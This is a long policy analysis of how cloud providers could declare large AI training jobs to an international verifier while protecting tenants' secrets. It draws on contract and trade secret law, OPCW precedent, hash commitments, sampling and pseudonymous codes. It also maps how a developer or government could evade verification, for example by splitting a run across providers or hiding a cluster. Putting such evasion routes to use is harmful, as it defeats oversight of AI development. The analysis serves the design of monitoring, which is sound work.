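The court that interprets a cloud contract may be in a different country from the chips. AWS assigns customers to a contracting company according to the country of their account, so a German tenant on standard terms deals with a Luxembourg company under Luxembourg law, even if the chips are in Virginia. A Luxembourg court might have to decide whether an American reporting duty counts as "the law" under the contract. The two CoreWeave contracts choose New York law and New York courts.

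### What a rival could learn from the specimen

American, EU and Chinese law define trade secrets in similar ways. The information must not be generally known, it must have commercial value, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A strict confidentiality clause is good evidence of those steps. A cloud customer that accepted standard terms with no promise about usage records would have a weaker claim.

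The specimen's dates and chip-hours could pass this test, because together they show how much a developer is spending on a model and when it might be ready. If the tenant paid $2 per chip-hour, an illustrative price, the job cost about $71 million. A rival could also make a rough guess at the model's size. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token (a fragment of text) that the model reads. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a given amount of computing. Applied to the specimen, this gives:

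- operations ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²
- 5.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120 ≈ 4.25 × 10²³
- square root of 4.25 × 10²³ ≈ 650 billion parameters
- 650 billion × 20 ≈ 13 trillion tokens

The guess could easily be wrong, because developers often train smaller models on much more text, many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and reinforcement learning follows different rules. The budget and the dates are more reliable. Rivals could use them to time their own releases, and they would know from the supplier's name where to look for spare capacity after the job ended. A hostile intelligence service would probably care more about the site.

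Much of this value disappears once the developer releases the model. A declaration filed after the job ends is therefore less sensitive than one filed before it starts, but an agreement that requires approval of large runs needs the earlier declaration.

A legal duty to declare would largely protect the provider from a trade secret claim, but a voluntary declaration would be risky even if the contract did not address it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity for reporting suspected crimes in confidence to federal, state or local officials or to a lawyer, which would not cover declaring a lawful job to a foreign or international verifier. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Since 2021, China's criminal code has included a similar offence of illegally providing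 trade secrets to organisations abroad. A prosecution over one invoice seems improbable, but company lawyers would advise against taking the risk.

### How secret the largest tenants really are

The names of the largest tenants are often already public. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. CoreWeave nevertheless named Microsoft in its 2025 prospectus as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. It later announced contracts worth up to $11.9 billion with OpenAI and about $14.2 billion with Meta. Nebius, another specialist cloud company, announced a $17.4 billion deal with Microsoft in September 2025 and also identified the site, in Vineland, New Jersey.

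The companies still withhold the details that a verifier would want. Anthropic and CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal in April 2026, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that they declined to give precise financial terms. A contract's value shows roughly how much capacity a developer has bought over several years, but not when a particular job ran, how many chips it used, or whether the developer was training a model or serving users.

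CoreWeave's shares rose 11% on the day of the Anthropic announcement, so investors evidently considered the identity of a large customer valuable news. A verifier's staff who learned of such a deal before it was announced could profit by trading on it, though the customer's name may be harmless once the deal is public.

Data-centre developers are more secretive with local governments. They often refer to projects by code names and ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Meta's site in Louisiana began as "Project Sucre", and Google's in Fort Wayne, Indiana, as "Project Zodiac". In 2025 and 2026, legislators in several states, including Florida and Wisconsin, introduced bills to ban or restrict such non-disclosure agreements.

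This secrecy is weak evidence that tenants must stay anonymous. The code names mainly protect negotiations over land, power and tax breaks, and the company usually identifies itself before the site opens. The bills concern what public officials may promise, so they wouldn't release a cloud provider from its contract with a tenant.

A dispute in The Dalles, Oregon, is more relevant to the chip-hours because it was about consumption. In 2021 the city sued to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures on the water used by Google's data centres, arguing that they were trade secrets. The city dropped the case the following year and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google continued to operate there, which suggests that companies sometimes overstate the harm from disclosure. But annual water use reveals much less about a developer's plans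 than the dates and size of a single job do.

### Who pays if the verifier leaks

A customer whose provider broke a promise of secrecy could sue for damages, and the amount would depend heavily on the contract. AWS and Google generally limit their liability to the fees for the previous 12 months. Google's limit doesn't apply if Google infringes the customer's intellectual property rights, which its terms define to include trade secrets. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has no limit for breaches of confidentiality and allows claims for lost profits. Its contract with Meta also removes the limit, but the unredacted parts don't clearly allow claims for lost profits.

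These remedies don't help the tenant if the provider files a lawful declaration and the verifier leaks it. Under both CoreWeave contracts, CoreWeave is protected from liability if it gave proper notice before a compulsory disclosure. The tenant would have to claim against the verifier, which would probably have immunity.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The director-general may waive an employee's immunity in a serious case, and a special commission considers disputes between the organisation and member states, but a company can't bring a case there. American courts offer companies little more recourse. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that international organisations covered by a 1945 immunity statute have the same immunity as foreign governments,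 which can be sued over commercial activities. Checking treaty declarations is hardly a commercial activity, and the treaty could grant the verifier broader immunity.

The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention gives chemical companies partial protection. It lets a company sue the US government for certain harms caused by members of an international inspection team, and it provides for sanctions against foreigners who knowingly take part in leaking an American company's secrets. An AI statute could copy this arrangement, so that the government that joined the treaty would bear the risk of the verifier's mistakes.

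Without such a provision, an American tenant might argue that a leak amounted to the government taking its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But the Court rejected Monsanto's claim for data it had submitted when the statute already gave notice that the government might disclose such data. A tenant that rented a cluster after Congress had required declarations would have had similar notice, so a clear promise of secrecy in the statute would strengthen the tenant's position.

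The tenant would find it difficult to prove its case under any of these routes. The provider, the reseller, the building's owner and the tenant's own staff might all know about the job, and the tenant would have to show who leaked the information and how much profit it lost. A compensation fund with fixed payments might work better than lawsuits.

### A contract clause for treaty declarations

Providers could prepare for an agreement by adding a clause to new contracts for large clusters. It might read:

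> The provider may declare any job above the order form's chip-hour threshold to the national authority named in that form. That authority may pass the declaration to the verifier. The declaration may contain only the customer's name, its parent company, the site, the dates and the chip-hours, and the recipients may use it only to check compliance with the agreement. The provider will send the customer a copy ten working days before making the declaration, unless the law forbids this, and will correct any errors. The customer consents to these disclosures and will obtain the same consent from anyone it resells the computing power to. All other confidentiality duties continue to apply.

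The restriction on use has a commercial precedent in Microsoft's customer agreement, which requires the findings of audits for unlicensed software to be confidential and "used solely to verify compliance". The list of fields would also make the consent more specific than consent to general terms of service, which Lu found courts treat inconsistently.

The clause would permit a voluntary declaration in version B and remove most of the tenant's trade secret objections. It would not bind the verifier, which is not a party to the contract, so the treaty would also have to contain the restriction on use. The tenant also can't consent on behalf of an employee whose name appears in the file, or waive the approval that Chinese law requires in version C. If the provider rents the building, its lease may contain a separate promise not to reveal the site.

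Contracts already signed are a bigger problem, because some run into the 2030s. AWS can change its standard terms by posting a new version on its website, but CoreWeave would have to ask Meta to accept the clause, and Meta could refuse or demand something in return.

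## Sending the declaration through a national authority

Under the contract clause above, the provider sends its declaration to a national authority, which passes it on to the verifier. Chemical companies have reported to the OPCW this way since 1997. For cloud computing, the same route would remove most legal obstacles in Europe and China but add one in the United States. It would also let each government read, edit or withhold the records before anyone abroad saw them.

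### What chemical companies declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, mainly by how useful they are to weapon-makers and to industry. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a state must declare any site that handles more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year. The declaration gives the operator's name, the address, the production capacity and the exact amounts the site made, used and traded.

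A chemical company's declaration doesn't name its customers. For domestic sales it gives only the kind of buyer, such as another manufacturer or a trader, and for direct exports it gives the country. A cloud declaration without customers' names would fail to identify the companies that an AI agreement is supposed to restrict.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make many plastics. States report each site's output of these chemicals in one of five ranges, from 30–200 tonnes up to more than 100,000 tonnes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The ranges are wide (two span a factor of ten), so they are a useful precedent for declaring the chip-hours of very large jobs as a range.

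States also report national totals for each chemical, and the American regulations use these totals to keep some companies' details from the OPCW. In Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, a copy of the regulations, "declared" facilities are those whose individual details go to the OPCW. Trading companies and "undeclared" facilities report their imports and exports to the US government, but the OPCW sees those figures only as part of the totals.

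### Who may read the figures

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the OPCW to request only the information it needs for its work. Article VII requires member states to keep confidential any information the OPCW gives them in confidence, and to use it only in connection with their rights and duties under the Convention. This limit on use is a precedent for barring states from using AI declarations for export control.

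The government that supplies a declaration decides whether to label it Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, based on how much damage a leak could do to a country, a company or the Convention. Under its revised confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), the OPCW can't lower the label without that government's written consent. The government may not use the label to conceal a violation.

OPCW staff need a reason connected with their duties to read a confidential file; seniority alone is not enough. For Highly Protected files, they also need written permission that specifies what they may see. The organisation records each time someone opens a file. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also requires it to give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read confidential information about activities there. As far as possible, staff must store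 information in a form that doesn't identify the plant it concerns.

Other member states can also ask for part of the declarations for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. They get a list of the companies, addresses, activities and chemicals, but not current production. An AI verifier could similarly tell its members where the declared clusters are without telling them how many chip-hours each tenant used.

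The OPCW's policy protects customer records even more strongly, giving a detailed customer list, with the quantities sold to each customer, as an example of Highly Protected information. In most inspections, the plant may keep such a list on site and show it to inspectors only while they are there. The company name and chip-hours in the specimen are the same kind of record. The Convention is therefore a good precedent for declaring data centres and letting inspectors see who the tenants are, but a poor one for routinely sending tenants' names abroad.

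### Leaks and disputes

A 20-member commission hears confidentiality disputes between the OPCW and its member states. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had brought the commission a dispute since its creation in 1997. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) describes members preparing for a mock case. The reported lack of disputes is mildly encouraging, though a government might prefer to deal with a leak quietly.

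The best-known breach concerned an investigation rather than an industrial declaration. Two former inspectors disputed the OPCW's findings on an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), one of them gave university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files. He also showed his own assessment of the evidence to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A version of this assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. The other inspector kept discussing Highly Protected material with staff after he left the organisation.

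The investigators interviewed 29 people and concluded that both men had deliberately broken the rules, but couldn't establish who had given the document to the website. The OPCW responded with compulsory training for all staff and a review of its rules. An employment tribunal later found that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured one of the men, and awarded him €20,000, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is strongly critical of both inspectors. The tribunal didn't rule on what had happened in Douma.

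Al-Bab also reports that in April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next door. A day later, it says, Russia's foreign minister read publicly from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England.

None of these incidents exposed a company's production figures, so they don't show that the OPCW handles industrial declarations badly. They all involved politically charged investigations, and an AI verifier would have many such investigations. If it suspected a leading American or Chinese developer of breaking the limit, governments, rivals and some of the verifier's own staff would have strong reasons to get hold of the investigation file. The verifier would be wise to keep its investigations on a separate system from its routine declarations.

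### The American law on chemical records

American chemical companies file their declarations under a 1998 act and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). The bureau's *Part 718* lists the kinds of confidential business information that the act protects, including financial, pricing and research data, and sales and marketing data other than shipment data.

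The main protection is section 6744 of title 22 of the U.S. Code. It exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask an American agency for its records, according to the official text on GovInfo. So a rival can't get a chemical company's declaration simply by asking for it. But the exemption doesn't let the company stop the government from sending the information abroad. The next subsection, reproduced in Civic Source's *22 U.S.C. § 6744*, requires the government to give it to the OPCW and other member states as the Convention provides.

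An AI statute could copy most of this, but Congress would have to leave out the clause in section 6744 under which the government shares the information with other federal agencies enforcing "any other law". In an AI statute, that clause would let export control officials see the declarations.

### Applying the route to the specimen

In version A, an Irish statute requiring a report to an office in Dublin would give the provider its legal basis. The office would then make the transfer under an agreement between public bodies. Article 32 of the Data Act would probably not apply to the transfer, because the article binds cloud providers, not government offices.

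Sending the declaration through the Irish office shifts responsibility for the transfer to that office, but safeguards are still needed. In the Belgian dispute over American account holders, the data protection authority reprimanded the finance ministry, not the banks. The German contact could bring the same complaint against the Irish office if the treaty didn't limit how the data could be used and how long it could be kept. If inspectors later read records on the provider's premises, the provider itself would be giving them access, so the treaty and the statute would have to cover inspections too.

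The EU could also set up one office for all its members. European nuclear operators already report their uranium and plutonium to the European Commission, which passes the accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A central office for AI could notice that a developer had split a job between Ireland and Finland before it sent anything to the verifier.

The national route helps most in version C. If the provider reported to a Chinese office, which then sent the file abroad, the government would make the disclosure itself, and the provider would no longer need approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law. The German tenant might dislike a Chinese ministry reading about its job first, but Chinese authorities already have other legal powers to demand such records.

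Sending the declaration through a national authority makes Version B harder, because the Commerce Department would receive it first. Under the Stored Communications Act, the provider would then need the tenant's consent or a new exception from Congress. Chemical manufacturers didn't have this problem, because they don't store or process other people's data for the public.

Congress might try to avoid the restriction by giving the job to a private clearing house, as it did with reports of child abuse images, but an express exception for declarations would be safer. Courts might treat the clearing house as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was a governmental entity under the Fourth Amendment, partly because of the special duties Congress had given it.

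### How much the authority should forward

A national authority could forward every declaration, forward only those above a threshold, or keep the records in its own country and let inspectors read them there.

| Filter | What goes abroad | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward everything | Every declaration in full | Only what providers failed to report |
| Forward above a threshold | Declarations of large jobs | Smaller jobs, including pieces of a run split between countries |
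| Keep records at home | Inspectors' findings, and perhaps a list of sites | Regular matching of tenants across countries, and quick warning of a violation |

If the national authority forwards everything, the verifier can make its own calculations. But if the law required reports on every rental, the verifier would hold the details of thousands of university groups and small companies that had done nothing unusual. That would make it harder to satisfy both the GDPR's proportionality test and the Fourth Amendment, and one successful hack could expose much of the industry. Forwarding everything makes sense only if the statute already limits reporting to large jobs, in which case it differs little from applying a threshold.

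A threshold leaves out most of these tenants but gives developers a reason to split their work. Suppose the authorities forward only jobs above 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the draft treaty. A developer training a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations could divide the run equally among four countries. Each part would use 0.75 × 10²⁴ operations, so no authority would forward anything. The developer might accept the slower exchange of data between sites.

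The authority should therefore add up each parent company's jobs before applying the threshold, so that a developer can't avoid it by splitting a run within one country. To make splitting across countries harder, the forwarding threshold could be lower than the treaty limit. The Convention similarly uses two thresholds for thiodiglycol, which states declare above one tonne and the OPCW inspects above ten. If authorities forwarded jobs above 10²³ operations, the developer in the example would have to split its run across more than 30 countries to stay below the threshold. But 32 of the specimen's chips would reach that level in about 90 days, so the declarations would cover many fairly small companies.

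Keeping the records in their home country fits the OPCW's treatment of customer lists and the view-only rules in the audit agreement with China. This option protects cloud customers best, but inspectors who read a company's name in Dublin and may not take it away can't match it to the same name in Virginia. To do that, they would need permission to take away at least the company's name, its parent and its total chip-hours.

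Inspections would also have to be more frequent than at most chemical plants, with less notice. An annual limit applies to OPCW inspections of Schedule 3 sites in each country. For a country with 100 such sites, the limit is eight a year, so an average site could go more than 12 years without an inspection. The OPCW also gives 120 hours' notice for these sites, which would leave a cloud provider ample time to alter a billing database.

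A combination seems better than any one of the three. The authority would forward the five company and job fields for developers above the threshold, and the provider would keep the other records for inspectors to read when they had a specific question.

### Governments that hide their own programmes

The main objection to the national route is that the government collecting the records may itself be breaking the agreement. The largest computing job in the United States or China could be a military project, and the national authority could leave it out of the declaration.

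The Chemical Weapons Convention has already had this problem. Syria joined in 2013 and declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. Al-Bab reports that the OPCW has since learned of more than 100 others that may have been involved. After more than 12 years, the OPCW still hasn't certified the declaration as complete. It found some of the gaps while Bashar al-Assad was in power, but made much more progress after he fell in December 2024. The new authorities have given it more than 50,000 pages of documents. A verifier of AI agreements couldn't count on a change of government, and a secret training run might take only a few months.

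A government could cheat in several ways, each of which calls for a different check. It could edit a true declaration after the provider filed it, withhold the declaration, or order the provider to file a false one. It could also run the job on its own machines, so that no provider created a record.

### Sealing the records when the job runs

The provider can make later edits to the declaration detectable with a cryptographic commitment. It runs the declaration through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string.

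For the specimen, this might go as follows:

1. When the job ends, the provider adds a long random number to the declaration, calculates the fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier.
2. The provider sends the full declaration and the random number to the national authority.
3. The authority forwards both to the verifier.
4. The verifier recalculates the fingerprint. If it doesn't match the one from step 1, someone has changed the declaration.

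If the verifier has a fingerprint but never receives a matching declaration, it knows the authority is withholding something and can ask for it. Inspectors could make the same comparison on site for records that stay in the country.

The random number matters because the fields are easy to guess. A rival that already suspected a particular tenant and site might have only 30 start dates, 365 durations and 10,000 chip counts to try. One graphics chip could check all of these roughly 110 million combinations in under a second. A 256-bit random number creates far too many combinations to check.

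The provider could also combine each day's fingerprints into one, so the verifier wouldn't learn how many jobs there were. The provider could later prove that a particular declaration was part of that day's batch without revealing the rest.

The fingerprint goes directly from the provider to the verifier, so it needs separate legal permission. Chinese law defines data broadly enough to include the fingerprint, so Article 36 could apply even though nobody could read anything from it. The Chinese authority could give a standing approval for fingerprints, which would be a fairly small concession. In Europe, leaving the contact's details out of the sealed file would avoid most GDPR questions.

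Commitments don't stop a provider from lying from the start. A government that controls the provider can have it seal a false declaration, and the fingerprint will still match. But the provider has to choose its lie while the job is running, before it knows which records the inspectors will examine or what other evidence they have.

### Checking a sample against the originals

Inspectors can test for false declarations by comparing some of them with invoices, bank records, access logs and electricity meters at the data centre. Suppose a country declares 200 large jobs a year and the inspectors pick 20 at random. If 10 of the 200 declarations are false, the chance of missing all 10 is:

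(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The inspectors would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one false declaration. If only one declaration is false, the chance falls to 10%, and they would have to check 180 of the 200 to raise it to 90%. Random checks would discourage a provider from routinely falsifying records, but they would probably miss a single run that a government wanted to hide.

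The tenant's own country could supply a second set of records. If Germany required its developers to declare the computing power they rented abroad, the verifier could compare their declarations with those from Ireland, the United States and China. The Convention allows a similar comparison, because both the exporting and the importing country report trade in scheduled chemicals. Comparing records wouldn't help when a Chinese developer rents from a Chinese provider, or an American developer from an American provider, and those are the cases where a government is most likely to help with concealment.

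### Counting chips and electricity

If a job leaves no billing record, the verifier has to look for the machines that ran it. It could add up the chips that manufacturers have sold into a country, subtract those in declared data centres and ask about the difference. In principle, this could reveal a military cluster that no provider has ever rented out.

The specimen's cluster equals about 2% of China's reported AI computing power in mid-2025, so the verifier would have to account for more than 98% of the country's capacity to notice that the cluster was missing. Smuggling, broken chips and domestic manufacturers that might not share their records would make this harder. As capacity grows each year, one cluster becomes a smaller share of the total.

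Electricity data are more useful for a single site than for a country. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt for each H100, including cooling, so the specimen would use 16 megawatts, or about 35 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. That is roughly a sixth of what a 100-megawatt data centre consumes at full power, and the operator would struggle to explain it as idle equipment. It is only about 0.001% of China's electricity consumption over three months, which is too little to notice in national figures.

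The verifier would therefore need meters at each declared site, and satellites or intelligence to find undeclared ones. The national authority shouldn't be the only source for the meter readings, since a government that edits declarations could also edit the readings. Inspectors could install their own meters or compare the operator's readings with the grid company's.

### How AI verification proposals protect secrets

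Most of the detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements would keep sensitive information in the data centre and send only the result of a check abroad. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were processing. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would use the snapshots to test whether the record was true, partly by repeating short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted. He also wanted to track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

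Such checks are much more intrusive than the specimen declaration, because they involve the tenant's code and data. If they worked, they could show whether the job was training or inference, which the declaration's nine fields do not. They would require the tenant's cooperation and, in the United States and Europe, separate legal authority to access customer content.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so that a government would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Harack and colleagues assume that states distrust one another's hardware and software, but conclude that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology. Their approach would require large investments in monitoring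 equipment, making it an expensive substitute for declarations.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. A government that insists on editing its providers' declarations could therefore make up for some of the lost trust by admitting inspectors more freely, while one that wants few inspections should expect to forward more records.

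Whistleblowers could matter most when the government itself is hiding a programme, because engineers at the data centre would know about an undeclared cluster. Their employment contracts and national secrecy laws will usually forbid them to talk about it. The Douma case shows how bitterly an organisation and its staff can disagree about whether someone is a whistleblower or has leaked confidential files. An AI agreement would need to protect an engineer who reports a hidden cluster to a named office at the verifier, and state that this protection doesn't cover giving customers' records to anyone else.

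## Reporting totals or codes instead of names

The tenant's main commercial risk comes from having its name next to its dates and chip-hours. A national authority could separate them before sending anything abroad, either by adding several tenants' jobs together and forwarding the total or by replacing each company's name with a code. Statistical offices and medical researchers have long used both methods. Both work best when many companies run similar jobs, but very few run jobs as large as the specimen.

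### How statistical offices protect companies in a total

Statistical offices publish totals for industries with few companies, such as a country's steel output. They need rules for deciding when a total would reveal one company's figure. The simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors, often three. If a total covers only two steelmakers, each can subtract its own output and learn the other's exactly.

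Under a dominance rule, the office withholds an industry's total if the largest company accounts for more than a set share of it, for example 75%, or if the largest two together exceed a higher share, for example 85%.

The p% rule measures the danger more directly. The office withholds a total if any contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p per cent, with p set at perhaps 10 or 15. The second-largest company is in the best position to do this. It subtracts its own figure from the total and takes the rest as an estimate of the largest company's figure, which is too high by whatever the smaller companies contributed. So a total passes only if:

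total − largest − second largest ≥ p% of the largest

Suppose three tenants ran large jobs in Ireland last quarter. Alder, the German tenant in the specimen, used 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, Birch used 0.9 × 10²⁵ and Cedar used 0.4 × 10²⁵. Ireland reports only the total. If Birch sees it, Birch can do the following sum, in units of 10²⁵ operations:

- Total: 5.1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 6.4
- Total minus Birch's own job: 6.4 − 0.9 = 5.5
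- Error, if Birch takes 5.5 as Alder's figure: 0.4 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 8%

The total covers three tenants, so it meets the minimum. It fails the other rules because Alder accounts for 80% of it, Alder and Birch together account for 94%, and Birch can estimate Alder's figure with an error below 10%. Cedar can estimate Alder's figure to within 18%, and an outsider who knows only that Alder is by far the biggest tenant can estimate it to within about 25%.

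Statistical offices wrote these rules for published figures, but a verifier can keep the total to itself, so that Birch never sees it. Birch's government might still see it if the verifier shares totals with its member governments, and the verifier's own staff can always make the outsider's estimate.

Someone can also combine several harmless totals to find one figure. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that a team made up of five of them earns €480,000, so anyone with both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. Quarterly totals for computing would have the same weakness. If Birch and Cedar use the same amount every quarter and the total rises from 1.3 to 6.4 when Alder arrives, the increase is the size of Alder's job.

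### What a verifier can check with a total

Adding more tenants to the total would protect Alder. One more job the size of Cedar's would double Birch's error to about 16%. Ireland could also add tenants by merging its total with those of other countries. But the more tenants a total covers, the less the verifier can learn about any of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A total of 6.4 × 10²⁵ could come from one developer at 64 times that limit or from 64 developers each at the limit.

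The verifier could work out a little more if it also knew the number of tenants. Three tenants with one job each could use at most 0.3 × 10²⁵ operations between them without exceeding the limit, so the verifier could tell from the Irish total that at least one of them had exceeded it. With 100 tenants, the total could be the same without any of them exceeding the limit.

A small total is more useful, because if all the tenants in a country together used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, none of them can have completed a prohibited training run there, and the verifier needs no names. Many countries might never have to identify a tenant, although one of their data centres could still have hosted part of a run that a developer split across borders.

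Authorities could also report how many jobs fell into each size range. A single job above 10²⁴ operations would give the verifier a reason to ask what it was, and the authorities would send the tenant's name abroad only after that request.

Totals suit limits on countries or sites better than limits on developers. If a treaty capped each country's AI computing, national totals like those in chemical declarations would give the verifier most of what it needed. The verifier could also compare a site's reported total with the site's capacity. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the operator reports 35.4 million, the verifier can ask about the other 7.8 million without knowing who the tenants are. If a site has only one tenant, however, the total reveals that tenant's usage.

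### Why hashing a company's name fails

Codes keep each job separate, so the verifier can compare it with the limit. They also let the verifier recognise the same developer in different declarations. One obvious way to make a code, running the company's name through a hash function like the one used to detect later changes to a declaration, would not reliably hide the name, because company names are easy to guess. Suppose an intelligence agency has a list of 50,000 companies that might plausibly rent a large cluster. An ordinary laptop can calculate at least a million hashes a second, so it could try the whole list and find the match in a twentieth of a second.

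The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) describe the same attack on people's names. They suggest generating the codes with hash functions designed for passwords, which are deliberately slow. Slowness alone would hardly protect a list this short, because even at one second per guess, a single computer would get through 50,000 names in under 14 hours.

Adding a fresh random number each time, as in the sealing method, would stop the guessing. But Alder would have a different code in every declaration, so the verifier couldn't add up Alder's jobs. *Guidelines on shaping technology according to GDPR provisions* (2021), a report on coding techniques, distinguishes "deterministic" codes from randomised ones. A verifier needs deterministic codes, which stay the same for the same company.

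### Keyed codes and who should hold the key

Whoever makes a keyed code calculates it from the company's name and a long secret number, the key, so a company gets the same code each time the key is used. Cryptographers call the result a message authentication code. Nobody can test a list of names against it without the key, and Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* therefore rates it a stronger technique than a simple hash. The key has to be truly random. The EDPB gives a random string of 20 letters and digits as a good example and warns against using a date.

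If providers coded names, the same company could end up with different codes, because one provider might write "Alder GmbH" and another "Alder AI". A registration number is safer. Many companies already have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks use to identify the parties to financial trades. The provider would code the number of the tenant's ultimate parent, so that all the subsidiaries in a group shared one code.

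Who holds the key matters more than which algorithm is used, because anyone with the key can test 50,000 names as easily as if the codes were plain hashes. If the verifier holds it, the verifier can work out the names behind the codes. If every provider has a copy, one dishonest employee could expose every provider's tenants. A better holder would be a small office that turns registration numbers into codes for providers and never sees the chip-hours. It should log every request and limit how many each provider can make, so that nobody could use it to code a whole list of guesses.

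The EDPB's guidelines set conditions for sending coded personal data abroad where foreign authorities might gain excessive access to it. The exporter must keep control of the key, store it in the European Economic Area or somewhere with equivalent protection, and assume that foreign authorities will use any other information they can reasonably get, even illegally. These conditions would make sense for company names too, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to let an office in Dublin hold the key to their own tenants' names. If each country used its own key, Alder would have different codes in Ireland and Virginia.

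### Recognising a tenant from the site, dates and size

Even if the key is safe, the rest of the declaration may identify the tenant. If newspapers have reported that Alder rents most of an Irish data centre, anyone who reads a declaration of 35.4 million chip-hours at that site could probably tell that the tenant is Alder. Similarly, anyone who saw a large job at Nebius's New Jersey site could guess that the tenant was Microsoft. One correct guess would also expose the tenant's jobs everywhere else, because its code would be the same at every site.

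Senders can remove "quasi-identifiers", the EDPB's term for details that can identify someone in combination, or make them less precise. A cloud declaration could give weeks instead of exact dates and a range instead of exact chip-hours. The verifier needs to know the site to check capacity, but the authority could put that in a separate file. One file would list the codes and job sizes without sites, and the other would give each site's total. Splitting the files wouldn't protect the only tenant at a site, because someone could match the site's total to a job of the same size.

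The authority could also change the key every year, so that a guessed code would soon stop working. It would have to issue both the old and new codes for training runs that lasted into January.

### A run split among six providers

Suppose an agreement limits each developer to 10²⁵ operations per training run, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Alder splits the specimen job equally among six providers, each of which supplies about 2,731 chips for 90 days:

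- Each job: 5.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6 = 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 15% below the limit
- All six jobs: 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about five times the limit

If providers report only jobs above 10²⁵ operations, the verifier learns of none of Alder's six jobs, whether reports use names or codes. Reporting has to start at a lower level, perhaps 10²⁴. If each provider then makes codes with its own key, Alder looks like six unrelated customers, each within the limit. If the providers share one key, the same code appears six times, and the verifier can add up the jobs and see that the total exceeds the limit.

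Codes also weaken the main objection to a low reporting threshold, which is that it covers many small companies and university groups. A laboratory that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations would appear only as a code, and nobody would need its name unless its total passed the limit. This may be the best use for codes, because smaller tenants are numerous enough to be hard to identify from a code, whereas the few largest are easy to recognise.

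Codes don't help if a provider misidentifies a customer's parent company. They also wouldn't reveal that two developers with different owners were secretly training one model together, because each developer would have its own code.

### Matching lists without showing them

A shared key requires a holder whom every government trusts. Private set intersection avoids this by giving each participant its own secret. The term covers several methods for finding the entries that two lists have in common without showing either list to the other side. One common version works because raising a number to the third power and then the seventh gives the same result as raising it to the seventh and then the third.

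The participants keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. With very large numbers, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the remainder to the secret power. Small numbers show the principle. Suppose everyone divides by 23, a public rule turns Alder's registration number into 5, one provider's secret is 3 and another's is 7:

- Secret 3, then 7: 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and 10⁷ leaves 14
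- Secret 7, then 3: 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 17, and 17³ leaves 14

Alder appears as 14 on both lists, although neither provider has seen the other's tenant names. A company on only one list gets a number with no match on the other.

The six providers also need to add up the jobs, so the full procedure has a few more steps:

1. Each provider lists its tenants above the reporting threshold and uses the public rule to turn each parent company's registration number into a large number.
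2. It attaches the size of each job, encrypted so that only the verifier can read it.
3. It raises each company's number to its own secret power, shuffles the list and passes it to the next provider.
4. The next provider applies its own secret, shuffles the list again and passes it on. When all six have processed a list, the last one sends it to the verifier.
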